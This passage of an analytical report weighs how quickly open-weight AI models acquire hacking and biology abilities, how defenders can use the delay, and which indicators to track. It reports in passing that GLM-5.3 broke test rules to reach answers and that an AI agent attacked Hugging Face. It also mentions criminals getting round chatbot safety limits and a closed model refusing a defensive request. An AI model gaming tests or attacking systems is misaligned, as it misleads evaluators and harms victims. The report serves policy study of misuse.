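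Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The gap depends on what is tested and when. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months in the first part of 2026.

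Scores can also mislead. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke the rules to reach some of its answers.

A restricted release changes who can be early. The next example uses invented lags, in months.

| Actor | Access lag | Time to adopt | First use, restricted release | First use, open release |
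|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company in the programme | 0 | 3 | month 3 | month 3 |
| Criminal group | 6 | 2 | month 8 | month 2 |
| Hospital outside the programme | 6 | 18 | month 24 | month 18 |

The criminals are a month ahead of the software company with an open release and five months behind it with a restricted one. The early users of a restricted release are large, well-known companies, the kind that adopted AI text late. The hospital is 16 months behind the criminals in both cases, so it benefits from a restricted release only if the software company uses its lead to fix the programs the hospital runs.

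Access lags also do not stop all misuse, and governments can change them abruptly. The September hacker used Anthropic's commercial coding tool alongside DeepSeek, so a company's restrictions on its strongest model did not keep criminals from using its other models. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, the Trump administration banned access to Mythos worldwide in June 2026 and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

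### Using the interval

Helen Toner of CSET, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), proposes using the interval to build defences. She calls it an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare.

The proposal rests on a difference between training the best model in the world and matching a fixed level of ability. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, so a government can watch the few organisations that can afford it. Matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Toner writes that what needs a world-class computing cluster at first can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of ability, so blocking it for good would mean watching more and more people.

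Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that governments could partly enforce nuclear controls, at enormous cost, because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Model weights, by contrast, are files that anyone can copy.

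Toner's examples of preparation include helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building new defensive tools with the best models, screening orders for sensitive biological materials and stockpiling protective equipment. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release a little, and forecasters can lengthen it by identifying a dangerous ability sooner. If a forecast comes four months before a model appears and open-weight versions follow six months later, defenders have ten months instead of six.

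Before the term came into use, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) urged governments to reduce the harm expected from an AI capability at a given level of spread, because controlling the spread becomes harder as more developers appear.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive at once. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes further and argues that progress in open-weight models has already made restricted release pointless.

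Critics also doubt that defenders use the time well. An article in Lawfare compares adaptation buffers to pandemic lockdowns, which work only with an exit strategy. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* supports this, reporting that since April 2026 the new models have sped up finding flaws but not fixing them. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, Schneier points out that many systems can't be patched and many others never are, though he expects AI to favour defenders in the long run.

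Publishing a fix can help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A defender's work therefore continues until the update reaches users' computers.

Another objection is that restrictions hurt defenders. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current restrictions excessive and probably counterproductive for security. Forlini reports that when an AI agent attacked the company Hugging Face in July, a closed model refused to help with the defence, and the company turned to GLM-5.2. This is a single case, and the refusal came from a safeguard against misuse, not from a delay in release. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a post on the Effective Altruism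 Forum, argues that enthusiasts overstate how easily new technology can give defenders the advantage.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the alarm itself is exaggerated. His *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* recalls similar fears when OpenAI withheld an early model years before. Blanco reports that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert had found no serious attack publicly attributed to it. This evidence is useful but not strong, because a month is short for an investigation and an attack using GLM-5.3 could easily go unattributed. *AI Hacking Incidents* names no model in 170 of its 289 entries.

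### Biological weapons

The low score for biological weapons should not reassure anyone, because the rule forecasts widespread adoption and even a single successful attack would matter. Experiments that measure uplift, the extra success a person gains from AI help compared with other means, provide better evidence.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other only the ordinary internet. Both groups started with little laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. About 5% of the AI group completed all the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference that was not significant.

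So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Those percentages are about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. If AI had doubled the number who finished from five to ten, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Pooling the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. The participants were beginners, so the trial provides little evidence about how AI affects trained biologists. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

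Novices gain from AI when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI answered over 17% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure seems to be an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4. On one test of long virology questions, the two groups scored about the same. Together, the two studies suggest that models supplied knowledge well before they could replace hands-on lab practice.

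AI companies' judgements have become more cautious. Toner quotes OpenAI's 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. By September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the company's lower risk threshold, which covers existing chemical and biological weapons. In November Anthropic judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

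Treating a model as having crossed a threshold is a decision about precautions. It doesn't show that any novice has made more progress in a laboratory, so it doesn't contradict the trial.

### Many small harms and a few large ones

Counts of adopters work well for forecasting harms that are frequent and small. Suppose 10,000 people misuse a tool and each does $100 of damage, for a total of $1 million. If a forecaster overestimates the number of misusers by 20%, the harm estimate is too high by only $200,000.

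If one more actor does $50 million of damage, the number of misusers rises by 0.01%, from 10,000 to 10,001, but total harm rises 51-fold, from $1 million to $51 million. Someone tracking only the number of misusers would miss this increase in harm.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. Expected harm in a year is

N × h + r × S,

where N is the number of small misusers, h the damage each does, r the expected number of large attacks a year and S the damage from one. Surveys and audits can pin down N and h. But r has to come from a record that is usually empty. If four years pass without a large attack, statistics can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75 attacks a year. With S at $50 million, the second term could be anything from nothing to about $37 million, and the first is still $1 million.

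*AI Hacking Incidents* counts each operation as one entry, so a break-in at 100 companies counts the same as one fake phone call. Forecasters of hacking should therefore count victims or losses as well as operations.

### Spam as an early warning

Forecasters have good reason not to dismiss small-scale misusers such as spammers, who test a tool's safeguards thousands of times a day, long before anyone attempts something worse. Even if the number of spammers doesn't predict rare disasters, their successes may show which safeguards fail.

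Several lessons from spam seem to apply to generative AI. ElevenLabs' $1 fee seems to have deterred some voice cloning, but CopyCop apparently avoided company controls by running an open-weight model, and DC Weekly's operators opened near-copies of the site after they were exposed. Hackers have the same options, and a company that had learned from spam would have expected them to switch models.

The argument is weaker for safeguards that spammers never encounter. A chatbot has little reason to refuse to polish an email, so its compliance doesn't show how it would answer a dangerous question on biology, where companies apply stricter limits. Spam also doesn't test physical obstacles, such as checks on who orders sensitive materials. SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 suggests that some models have no working safeguards in either area, but evaluators found this by asking the model directly, without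 waiting for spam to appear.

### Indicators to track

A forecaster could follow these measures, most of which somebody already publishes:

| Indicator | Latest figure | What would bring the forecast forward |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight gap in hacking ability | 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI), 4 to 7 (AISI) | A shorter gap |
| Share of reported AI attacks in which AI did attack work | 45% in 2026 | A rising share in espionage as well as crime |
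| Cost of a successful break-in | About $50 in one campaign | The same cost against well-defended targets |
| Flaws attackers exploited before the vendor knew of them | 22 in August 2026 | Several more months at that level |
| Time from finding a flaw to users receiving the fix | No regular series | A longer time |
| Life of a workaround for chatbot safety limits | Days to a week on criminal forums | A longer life |
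| Novices who finish the core laboratory tasks with AI | About 5%, mid-2025 models | A clear lead over the internet-only group |

One month's count of exploited flaws is a small sample, even if it looks alarming beside Google's averages, which Otto reports as eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026. The count also rises when defenders search harder, as NewsGuard's count did. Attempted attacks would be a worse measure, because after vendors fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, and most did not work.

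The missing series on fixes may be the most useful one to start, since it would show whether defenders are using the adaptation buffer. The laboratory figure is the most out of date. A new trial with current models would need about 320 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the 7% completion rate, which is roughly four times the total number of people in the trial by Hong and colleagues.
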